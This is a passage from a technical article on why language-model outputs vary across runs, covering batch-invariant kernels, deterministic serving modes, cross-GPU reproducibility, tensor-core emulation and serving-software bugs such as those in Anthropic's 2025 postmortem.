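Large commercial models also vary. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports the results of 50 identical requests at temperature zero to each of three Claude 4.5 models, under three conditions. The number of distinct outputs ranged from 3 to 21. The differences were superficial by the study's measure, since each model preserved the same number of software tests in every output. A small model on a local machine gave 50 identical outputs in two of the three conditions. This fits the batching explanation, because a local machine with one user has no other traffic. But batching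 isn't proven to be the cause, since a provider may also send identical requests to different kinds of hardware.

Outsiders can no longer run this experiment on the newest commercial models. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that two GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a temperature setting, while Google's Gemini models accepted one and ignored it. Without greedy decoding, a customer can't tell whether two answers differ because of rounding or a random draw.

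It also takes many repetitions to show that a model is stable. The same study sent each request five times. If an answer has a 45% chance of changing on each run, all five runs will still agree about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Five matching answers therefore rule out only very unstable behavior.

### Why a fixed seed doesn't prevent divergence

When a model samples its tokens at random, fixing the seed repeats the random draws but does not fix the probabilities. In the customer-support example, any draw below about 0.637 made the agent look up the order. If rounding on a busier server lowered this boundary to 0.635, a draw of 0.636 would make the agent escalate the case instead. The token changes only when the draw falls in the narrow range between the old and new boundaries.

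Many serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, sample in a different way. Karvonen and colleagues describe the method, known as the Gumbel-max trick. The software draws a random number *g* for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest value of

$$z_i + T g_i$$

where *z* is again the token's score and *T* the temperature. The seed fixes every *g*, but rounding can still change every *z*. What matters now is a near-tie between the totals. A token that the model scored well below the leader can be involved if its random number was high, so a wide gap between the scores no longer protects the original choice.

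A seed also restores the original draws only if the generator supplies them to the same steps in the same order, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. If several requests share one generator, an extra request from another user can shift all later draws. Giving each request its own seed avoids this, but it doesn't prevent differences in rounding.

Karvonen and colleagues had a second computer read the original text and, at each position, work out which token it would have chosen with the same seed. More than 98% of the tokens matched. That is enough to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises, which was their purpose, because they can average over many tokens. It is much less useful for replaying a particular failure, because if 1% of tokens differ, a 100-token answer has about a 63% chance of diverging.

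## Making results independent of server load

An ordinary server changes the order of addition when the batch size changes. To prevent this, developers can write batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size, or keep the ordinary kernels and control the batch size.

Thinking Machines took the first approach in September 2025. Many of a model's calculations treat each number separately, so the order of addition doesn't affect them. The remaining ones are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, which are progressively harder to make batch-invariant.

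### Normalization

The kernel rescales the numbers that represent each token using the average of their squares, which requires one long sum per token.

In the batch-invariant version, a single core computes the whole of each sum. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several tokens, and the order within each sum stays the same. If there are fewer tokens than cores, the kernel leaves the spare cores idle instead of splitting the sums. This adds little time, because a small batch runs quickly anyway.

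### Matrix multiplication

A matrix multiplication kernel divides its output matrix into tiles and assigns each tile to one core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output divided into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 of them, too few to occupy a large GPU, so an ordinary kernel may split the sums across cores or switch to a different tile size or multiplication instruction.

Thinking Machines compiled one kernel, with one tile size, one instruction and no splitting, and used it for every batch. The grid has a row for each token in the batch and a column for each of the layer's outputs, usually thousands, so even a small batch makes a fair number of tiles. The kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, and the slowdown was greatest at very small batch sizes.

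Gond and colleagues measured a larger loss with the same kernel. For one of the matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B, NVIDIA's library reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion, 63% less. The batch-invariant kernel didn't use some newer GPU features, so part of this gap comes from unfinished engineering rather than the fixed order.

### Attention

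For each token, the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. To produce the next token, attention compares the current token with all the stored keys. It then adds up the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the current token best. The number of values to add grows with the length of the text.

The layout of the keys and values can change the order in which attention sums its terms. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 positions, and the server has stored 80 positions and is processing 48 more. A kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the stored positions and two for the new ones, but all 128 positions processed together would fill four blocks. To avoid this difference, the server adds the new keys and values to the stored ones before attention starts, so the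 kernel always works through one continuous list.

Splitting the sum is the harder problem. When the model generates a token for a single long text, a kernel that never splits the sum leaves most of the GPU idle and can cause a long delay. Thinking Machines therefore kept the splits but changed the rule for where to make them.

An ordinary kernel divides a text evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy. On a quiet server, it might divide a text with 1,000 stored positions into four pieces of 250. On a busier server, other requests occupy some of the cores, so two pieces of 500 might be enough. The first 500 values would then form one partial sum instead of two, and the total could round differently.

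The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, it cuts after positions 256, 512 and 768, leaving 232 positions in the last piece. Four cores can process the pieces at the same time on a quiet server, or a single core can process them in turn on a busy one. In both cases, each piece holds the same positions, and the kernel combines the partial sums in the same order.

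Always using four equal pieces would not be enough. The server might process token 1,000 alone, just after the model has generated it, or together with the next 200 tokens, as part of a long prompt. Each piece would hold 250 positions in the first case and 300 in the second, so the cuts in token 1,000's sum would move. With pieces of 256, the cuts are in the same places in both cases.

Servers also read long prompts in chunks, and they have to split prompts between chunks at the same cuts. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time and uses pieces of 2,048. Ordinary SGLang would fill the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. That would split the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, at a point that depends on the length of another user's prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang takes only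 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

### What batch-invariant kernels cost

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds, 62% more than standard vLLM. Later the same month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, which used several of the same kernels.

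The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (April 2026) describes a more thorough version. DeepSeek wanted its models to compute identical numbers in training and in use, so it wrote batch-invariant kernels for both. Its main attention kernel gives each text to a single core. When the texts don't divide evenly among the cores, the last few would leave most of the GPU idle, so a second kernel spreads each of these over several cores. DeepSeek designed this kernel to add the numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible.

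DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own and stopped splitting sums in most cases. After further optimization, its matrix multiplication was at least as fast as the splitting method in most major scenarios.

A server can switch kernels without losing batch invariance if they add in the same order, as DeepSeek's pair of attention kernels demonstrates. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to keep fast kernels. Many of them are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, but the server chooses new settings for each batch. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, that choice depends on 26 values, only three of which vary with the batch. Detent replaces those three with constants tuned in advance to the server's usual traffic.

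On servers with four GPUs, Detent took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard software. The deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard software. The highest figures come from overloaded servers, where requests waited in a growing queue. When Xin and colleagues reduced the load in two such cases enough to stop the queue growing, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent. LMSYS reported a much smaller slowdown of 34%, measured on fixed sets of 256 requests to a small model on one GPU.

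Detent's speed depends on the traffic staying the same. With constants tuned for short chats, a server reading long documents took up to 4.17 times as long per token as it did with the right constants.

### Current support in vLLM and SGLang

Operators can now turn on a deterministic mode in either program with a single server-wide setting. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page still described the feature as beta. It works on NVIDIA's A100 and later data-center GPUs, and on some AMD and Intel chips. The list of tested models includes DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but not DeepSeek-V4. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page lists several sets of attention kernels that operators can choose from. One of the most common, FlashInfer, can't reuse the keys and values from earlier requests in this mode, so the server has to reprocess repeated prompts.

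The modes don't make every result repeatable. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's next-token scores bit by bit while changing four things: the batch, the chunks in which the server read the prompt, whether the model had generated the text or received it as a prompt, and whether the keys and values were fresh or kept from another request.

With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison, as did SGLang's with the FlashAttention-3 kernels. With Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, both modes failed all four tests. This table gives the number of matching comparisons for Gemma, using FlashAttention-3 except in the last row:

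| Serving software | Different batches | Different chunks | Generated or read | Fresh or reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, deterministic | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, standard | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

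vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so an operator should check the list before relying on the mode.

For replay, the comparison between generated and read text matters most. The model originally generated its answer one token at a time, but when an engineer restarts it from a transcript, the server reads the whole transcript in a few large steps. If the two methods round differently, the restarted model works from slightly different keys and values, even at the same batch size. SGLang's deterministic mode had this problem with Llama too when it used a different set of attention kernels, Triton. It passed every batch test, but generated and read text matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

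Qin and colleagues wrote Vosti, the serving program in the last row, to remove all four kinds of difference. They used automated proof tools to show that none of these changes can affect a score, assuming, among other things, that the GPU compiler works correctly. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than SGLang's.

Random sampling can also make a seeded answer depend on the other requests in its batch. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode repeated its seeded answers as long as every request in the batch used ordinary sampling. When they added one request that used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, the seeded answers changed in all 20 tests.

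### Position invariance

If the server can keep the batch size constant, it doesn't need batch-invariant kernels. Most ordinary kernels are already position-invariant, meaning a request gets the same result anywhere in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, define the two properties formally. Let F_n be a kernel's calculation for a batch of n requests, X = (x_1, …, x_n). The kernel is batch-invariant if

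$$x_i = x'_j \implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

for all batch sizes n and m and all places i and j. In other words, the same input gives the same output in any batch. A position-invariant kernel only has to satisfy

$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

where P is any reordering of the batch. Reordering the requests reorders the results and changes nothing else, but the batch size n is the same on both sides.

In the earlier three-digit example, the sum of 1000, 4 and 4 was either 1000 or 1010, depending on the order. Suppose a kernel computes 1000 in batches of eight and 1010 in batches of one. The kernel isn't batch-invariant, but every request in a batch of eight gets 1000, regardless of its position. A server that always fills its batches to eight, with dummy requests if necessary, will therefore produce 1000 every time. This assumes that the content of the other requests doesn't affect the result,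 which is true of most models.

Two common operations lack position invariance. Attention kernels that split their sums may place the cuts based on the lengths of all the texts in the batch. Ring all-reduce, which adds up results from several GPUs, does so in different orders for different parts of the batch. A server that relies on position invariance has to turn off this kind of attention splitting and add up the GPUs' results in a fixed order.

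The kernels also have to give the same result each time they run on the same input. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that NVIDIA's cuDNN attention, running on an H100 GPU, gave different texts for the same prompt even though the prompt was alone in its batch. At step 280, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single rounding step in BF16, and a different token then had the highest score. With cuDNN attention disabled, all the runs matched.

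### LLM-42: checking tokens and rolling back

Gond and colleagues released LLM-42 in January 2026. They based it on the observation that batching rarely changes a token. The server generates tokens quickly in ordinary batches, then checks them in a separate pass of fixed size. Position invariance makes the result of the check repeatable.

Suppose the server has confirmed token A and then generates B, C and D. The model then checks these by reading all four tokens in a single pass and choosing a next token after each. If it chooses B, C, D and E, the server accepts them all, including the new token E. If it chooses B and then X, the server keeps B and X, discards C and D, and continues from X. Even a failed check therefore adds at least one token to the answer.

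The server sends tokens to the user only after the check. It also replaces the keys and values from the fast pass with those from the check, because small differences in them could change a later token.

Checking takes much less time per token than generating, because the model processes many tokens at once. Longer checks are more efficient, but each mismatch then wastes more work. The server recomputed about 7% of tokens with 32 tokens per check, and 46% with 256. LLM-42 therefore combines short stretches from several requests into one large check.

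The main advantage of LLM-42 is that customers can ask for determinism on individual requests. In one test, standard SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for a batch of 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second, because every request in a batch goes through the same kernels. LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second with the same mix of requests.

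Other groups' tests were less favorable to LLM-42. Xin and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent on live traffic. With 2% of requests marked as deterministic, a typical request took 15% to 20% longer with LLM-42 than with Detent, which makes every request deterministic. With all requests marked, it took about four to five times as long. However, LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster on one offline workload with few marked requests.

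Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token to different subnetworks, which changes the result far more than the rounding itself. Chu and colleagues' MarginGate runs the check only when the top scores are close enough for rounding to matter.

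### CoRun: filling every batch to the same size

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues released in August 2026, controls the batch size from the start, so it needs no check. It processes each prompt alone, so other requests can't affect the calculation. When it generates tokens, it pads every batch to 256 places with dummy entries. It also ties random numbers to each request rather than to its place in the batch, which makes seeded sampling reproducible too.

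In tests with three large models, CoRun generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode, but it is usually slower than standard vLLM. In one example with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with the standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with the batch-invariant kernels.

CoRun is inefficient on a server with few requests. When only one request was active and the batch had more than 64 places, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant kernels because nearly all its computation went to dummy entries. It also reads prompts one at a time, which causes delays. When 256 requests arrived together, it read prompts for the first 30 seconds before generating the rest of the answers. CoRun is therefore better suited to large offline jobs, such as running a test suite, than to a chat service whose traffic rises and falls.

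Zhao and colleagues checked that CoRun repeats its answers by using 32 prompts per model, each run alone and in a batch. The answers and the probabilities of the chosen tokens all matched, but each answer had at most eight tokens, so there were few chances for a near-tie between tokens. Their proof gives better support, showing that two runs in the same state before a token will be in the same state after it, provided every kernel has the required invariance.

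BlockLock makes the result of a chosen request repeatable while still processing prompts in batches. It pads each prompt to a multiple of 64 tokens and batches a fixed number of prompts of the same padded length. The chosen request keeps its position in the batch while the other prompts change. One version took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and was more than twice as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode. The result is repeatable only if the batch size stays the same.

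### Choosing which requests to cover

Operators rarely know in advance which request will fail. If they serve all traffic deterministically, they can later replay any request using only its input tokens, its settings and the same software and hardware, without knowing what else the server was doing. This is worth a substantial slowdown for test suites, where a company may choose a model based on a small difference in scores. For a busy public service, Detent's slowdown of 4% to 17% is much easier to justify than that of the built-in modes.

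An operator could instead mark only selected requests for deterministic processing, such as those from agents that can delete files or move money. This works when the dangerous requests are easy to recognize, but a failure in an unmarked request will be as hard to repeat as before. It also saves little time if making all traffic deterministic slows responses only slightly. Detent added only 3.5% to 5.1% to the typical response time in the test where it beat LLM-42. Selection makes more sense for operators who can't find or write fast batch-invariant kernels for their model.

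Using deterministic mode only to investigate failures adds the least overhead. When LMSYS introduced SGLang's deterministic mode, it recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. An engineer can start a separate copy of the model in deterministic mode and rerun the failure there. If she then removes a sentence from the prompt and the answer changes, she knows that the batch size didn't cause the change.

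However, a deterministic rerun may not match an original run from an ordinary server. The batch-invariant kernels always add in the same order, but the server may have used a different one. Suppose the agent deleted the wrong backup because "2026" scored one rounding step higher than "2025". With the batch-invariant kernels, "2025" might score higher, and the agent would then delete the right backup in every rerun. Repeating the rerun would give the engineer no new information, and she might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't make this mistake, or that her latest prompt change had fixed it.

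Most failures probably don't depend on such a small difference. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 math problems through standard SGLang at three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Qi and colleagues report that changing the batch altered the model's tool call in 2 of 188 requests. If a failure doesn't recur in a deterministic rerun, one possible explanation is a near-tie in the original run.

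Two deterministic systems can also produce different results, because each adds numbers in its own order. Even Detent can produce different texts with the constants it chose for light and heavy traffic, since only the light-traffic set splits the attention sums. An operator who uses Detent should save the constants with each request. If the original server was not deterministic, the engineer needs a record of its batch sizes to repeat the original order of addition.

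## Recomputing the exact numbers later or on another chip

Suppose the agent was running on an ordinary server with NVIDIA A100 GPUs when it deleted backup-2026, and the operator has since replaced them with B200s. A bit-exact replay then has to reproduce the rounding of both the old kernels and the old chip.

### Repeating a run on the same type of chip

In June 2026, Cankaya reported tests of whether ordinary servers allow this. The tests ran unmodified vLLM and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, on rented NVIDIA GPUs with no deterministic settings. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. When comparing generated text, the tests made every run continue from the same tokens, so that one changed token couldn't affect everything after it.

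At a given batch size, repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the chip model, the software, the number format and the division of the model among GPUs stayed the same. A100s from two cloud companies produced the same results, so the runs didn't need to use the same physical card. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100, but between versions 11.8 and 12.1 the model's internal values changed by 1% to 5%.

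Operators can divide a model among GPUs by giving each GPU some of the layers. This had no effect on the numbers, because the GPUs only pass finished results along. Operators can also split the calculations within each layer among several GPUs, but then an exact replay has to use the same number of GPUs.

For texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped mattering while the model read the prompt but still mattered while it generated its answer.

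The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Operators compress weights to save memory, and a kernel converts them back during the calculation. Cankaya tested Qwen3-8B in a compressed format called GPTQ. Repeated runs matched with a kernel named Marlin but differed when Marlin was turned off and vLLM used ExLlama, a kernel that relies on atomic adds. The same model was repeatable in another compressed format, AWQ. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large Chinese reasoning model, varied from run to run because of how the software converted its 4-bit weights.

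An engineer can't recover a run that depended on thread timing from any practical record, so before a failure happens, the operator has to choose a kernel whose results don't depend on timing.

### What the operator should record

For runs without atomic adds, Cankaya lists five things to record:

1. The chip model.
2. The exact weights, in the number format the server used.
3. The division of the model among GPUs, separately for reading prompts and for generating text.
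4. The software versions and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change, so the operator can save them once for each setup. Recording the batch size adds one whole number per generated token. Servers that read prompts and generate text in the same pass also have to record what each request in the batch was doing and how long its text was, because both affect the dimensions of the matrices.

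The engineer still needs the input tokens and sampling settings of the failed request, but not the other users' text, which doesn't affect the numbers. She can fill the rest of the batch with dummy requests of the right lengths.

She also needs something from the original run to compare with the rerun. Storing every intermediate number would take far too much space, so Cankaya suggests storing a hash of a single late result, such as the last layer's output at the last token of a long text. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one bit produces an unrelated code. The last layer's output depends on all the earlier layers and tokens, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the whole calculation was the same.

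Matching hashes aren't quite proof of an exact replay, because rounding can erase small differences along the way. When Cankaya compared two matrix libraries on an H100, 0.47% of the numbers differed after one multiplication, but only 0.09% differed after the addition that followed. If the hashes don't match, the engineer knows something in her record is wrong or missing, but not what it is or how much it matters.

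### Why a different chip gives different numbers

A complete record isn't enough to reproduce the original numbers on a different type of chip. When Cankaya repeated A100 runs on an H100, the results differed from the originals by about the same amount whether or not the batch size matched. Qi and colleagues treat each GPU architecture as a separate deployment in their guarantee for BlockLock. NVIDIA promises bit-for-bit identical results from its matrix library only for the same version, architecture and number of cores, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*.

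Part of the difference comes from the tensor cores, the GPU's special units for multiplying blocks of numbers. A tensor core adds several products in one step. It lines them up with the largest one, cuts off any digits beyond a fixed width and adds what remains. NVIDIA doesn't document the details, so Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked them out by feeding the chips specially chosen numbers. They then wrote software models of the tensor cores and corrected them until they matched the chips on large sets of random inputs. For 16-bit numbers, they found these differences:

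| GPU | Products added in one step | Binary digits kept after the point |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

Suppose a tensor core adds 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵. The last number needs 25 binary digits after the point. An A100 drops it and returns 0, while an H100 keeps it and returns 2⁻²⁵.

Two chips that agree in one number format may differ in another. The H100 and B200 match for 16-bit numbers, but the H100's dedicated 8-bit mode keeps 13 digits after the point, while the B200's keeps 25.

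GPUs also approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots using tables built into the chip. Cankaya found that the results could be up to two units off in the last binary digit, and that the tables depend on the chip's architecture.

The software adds another difference by choosing different kernels for different chips. The tensor cores of the A100 and the L40S treat 16-bit numbers identically, but when Cankaya ran a 16-bit model on both chips, its internal values differed almost as much as between an A100 and an H100. Cooper and colleagues separated the effects of the hardware and the kernel choice. When they ran the same tensor-core kernels on all three chips, the A100 and L40S matched in all nine test cases, and the H100 never matched either. When they let NVIDIA's library choose the kernels for a set of 32-bit multiplications, the A100 and L40S differed in all seven cases.

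Chips may use different kernels partly because they have different numbers of cores. Cooper and colleagues applied a common rule for keeping all cores busy to one of their matrix multiplications. The rule split each sum into 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100.

### Making future runs agree across chips

Making the rounding errors much smaller can get the same text from different chips. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast does this by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits, one layer at a time, for the calculations. It needs 34% less memory than running the whole model in 32 bits. They tested it on 500 math problems with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, varying the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. Fewer than 3.4% of the problems gave different texts in different setups, compared with more than 90% in ordinary 16-bit calculations (BF16).

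Cooper and colleagues later compared an A100, an L40S and an H100, using three models and four sets of problems. In BF16, the output text differed between chips for 31% to 100% of the problems. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%, and to zero in seven of the twelve pairings of model and problem set.

The underlying numbers still almost never matched. The A100 and L40S gave the same gap between the top two scores at only 4.0% of positions, and each matched the H100 at only 2.3%. LayerCast therefore usually gives token-exact but not bit-exact replay. Higher precision can't guarantee the same tokens either, because some near-ties are extremely close. In these models, making the rounding differences ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer.

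Cooper and colleagues released their own method, ReproFuse, in September 2026. It also calculates in 32 bits, but it fixes the order of the calculations. ReproFuse replaces the kernels for the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that involve the model's weights and make up most of its arithmetic. The new kernels use the GPU's ordinary cores instead of its tensor cores. The basic instruction of the ordinary cores multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the international standard IEEE 754 specifies every bit of the result.

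ReproFuse chooses kernel settings based only on the dimensions of the matrices, so every GPU uses the same ones. It also splits long sums at the same places on every chip and adds the parts in the same order. In seven test cases, the linear layers gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. With LayerCast, none of the seven matched on all three GPUs.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. LayerCast writes a 32-bit copy of each weight matrix to memory and reads it back, whereas ReproFuse reads the 16-bit weights and converts them inside the kernel. Avoiding tensor cores still slows ReproFuse down. In a typical case, its kernels took 2.4 times as long as a lower-precision tensor-core version when generating text, and 5.6 times as long when reading prompts.

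ReproFuse leaves attention, normalization and sampling to the ordinary software. In tests of complete models, this changed the generated text for only one problem. At one position, the H100 computed an exact tie between two tokens, while the other two chips computed a tiny gap. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the first layer's attention kernel on the H100. The final answer was the same on all three chips.

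The intermediate numbers differed far more often than the text. The A100 and the L40S produced the same gap between the top two scores at 98.4% of positions, but in comparisons with the H100 the gap matched at only 9.6%. An engineer who moves a ReproFuse run to an H100 can expect the same text, but not bit-identical scores.

NVIDIA offers a similar guarantee for plain sums in CUB, a library for GPU programmers. One of its settings sorts numbers into fixed ranges by size before adding them, which gives the same total on different GPUs.

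All three methods only make future runs repeatable. They don't reproduce the rounding errors of the ordinary 16-bit kernels, so they can miss a failure that depended on a near-tie.

### Emulating the original chip in software

To recover the original numbers without the original chip, a program has to imitate the chip's arithmetic, including which digits it cuts off. An ordinary CPU can do this exactly, though slowly.

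Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) emulated the matrix multiplication of three generations of NVIDIA tensor cores in *Hawkeye*. They found the order of addition by giving groups of products values that should cancel out. If a group is added up separately, its large values cancel before the small values outside it are added, so the small values aren't lost. On A100-type chips, the running total and the first eight products behaved as one group, and the other eight products were added afterwards. On H100-type chips, all sixteen products were added to the running total at once.

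The emulator matched the GPUs in all 100,000 multiplications of random 16 by 16 matrices. Hawkeye doesn't cover attention, and Badash and colleagues didn't combine Hawkeye with a complete model, leaving that to future work.

Cankaya built an emulator for a complete model, Qwen3-4B, using Khattak and Mikaitis's findings for the tensor cores. To imitate the chips' approximations, Cankaya ran the special instructions on real GPUs and saved the results, including the exponential of every possible 32-bit input. The emulator also copies small decisions by NVIDIA's compiler. In one place, for example, the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, so the result is rounded once instead of twice.

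The emulator reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers that Cankaya compared for an attention block processing 4,000 tokens on an A100. The feed-forward block, which makes up the rest of each layer, matched on four types of GPU, and a full pass through all 36 layers matched on an A100. These tests covered only processing a text, not generating one, which often uses different kernels.

Emulation requires identifying the kernel the original software used. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library, is closed-source, but it can report which kernel it would choose for given matrix dimensions, so Cankaya compiled a catalog of its choices. On the H100, the emulator still failed to match the original for a text of 100 tokens. cuBLAS used a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet, and 37.9% of the numbers in one multiplication differed. At 250 tokens and above, everything matched.

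Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to close this gap in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. They worked out the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers by using a large number, its negative and a tiny number. If the tiny number is added to the large one before the large number and its negative cancel, rounding erases it; otherwise, it remains in the result. By moving the large pair along a sum of 576 products, they found that cuBLAS had divided the sum into three parts of 192.

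They then wrote GPU kernels that add in the same order. Their outputs matched those of cuBLAS byte for byte on the H100 and two newer chips, except where a bug made cuBLAS leave out the last few products. An exact replay of a run affected by the bug would have to leave out those products too.

These kernels run on a GPU, so they are much faster than a CPU emulator, reaching 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed on large multiplications. They could make it practical to repeat one chip's matrix multiplications on another, most plausibly between the H100 and the B200, whose tensor cores give the same results for 16-bit numbers. Yang and colleagues have not tested this, and they analyze attention only in theory.

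### Models and chips that emulation doesn't cover

Cankaya's emulator handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but most of the largest models are mixture-of-experts. Several of these gave identical bits in repeated runs on the same type of GPU, even with about 120,000 tokens of text. Cankaya inspected the code of one and expects that emulating it would require no new kinds of arithmetic, but has not emulated that model. Some servers split the subnetworks of these models between a CPU and a GPU, so an operator would also have to record where each subnetwork runs. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that earlier work on deterministic inference doesn't address this placement.

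These emulators imitate only NVIDIA chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) provides software models of the matrix units in three generations of AMD GPUs. An engineer replaying a language model's run on one of these chips would also need to know how AMD's kernels order their sums and how the chip approximates functions such as the exponential.

Emulation is also slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, Hawkeye took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. At that speed, the matrix multiplications needed to read 4,000 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model would take about three hours. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, they would take more than three days.

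Cankaya is more optimistic, assuming that a server CPU could do about 16 trillion operations per second without emulation and at most a tenth of that with it. Hawkeye managed under 3 billion on an M4 Pro. The M4 Pro is a much smaller processor, and Badash and colleagues had not fully optimized their code, but the two emulated speeds still differ by a factor of several hundred.

A few days of computing may be acceptable for one serious failure, but not for testing dozens of changes to a prompt. If the original type of GPU can still be rented, running the original software on it is faster and also works for attention, mixture-of-experts models and proprietary kernels.

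## Failures caused by the serving software

A model with correct weights can still give a wrong answer if the software runs it incorrectly. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 3. The task was to calculate the total cost of two $7.50 subs, two $1.50 bags of chips and two $1.00 cookies, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. With the Transformers library, the model gave the correct answer, $29. vLLM ran the same weights without reporting an error, but the model's total was $100. It had priced each item correctly, then added the prices as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45.

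Five of every six layers in Gemma 3 use sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend to only a limited number of recent tokens. A configuration mistake in vLLM applied this limit to every layer. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by nearly 30%, and developers took three months to find the cause. An engineer who reran a failed prompt only in the Transformers library would have seen the correct answer and might have blamed the original error on chance.

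Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved reports of such silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. They found 30.6% of the causes in the general serving framework, 25.5% in the code that defines each model and 24.5% in kernels. The other 19.4% involved limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each fault had different symptoms on different machines.

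One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. At the initial rate, an engineer who resent a failed request in a new session would have had a 99.2% chance of reaching the right kind of server.

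A configuration mistake on the TPU servers caused another fault, which began on August 25. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

### The compiler fault

The remaining fault also affected how the TPU servers chose tokens. Claude's servers use top-p sampling, which selects tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then draws from those. The software therefore has to find the most probable tokens, and on TPUs it divides this work among several chips.

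The model computed the probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in FP32. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to FP32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions and sometimes produced different results. In a simplified example, one operation computes the highest probability as 0.401, and another keeps only the tokens that reach this value. If the second operation has that probability rounded to 0.400, it discards the most probable token.

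In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers traced the problem to a difference in numerical precision and rewrote the sampling code. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had removed the cause.

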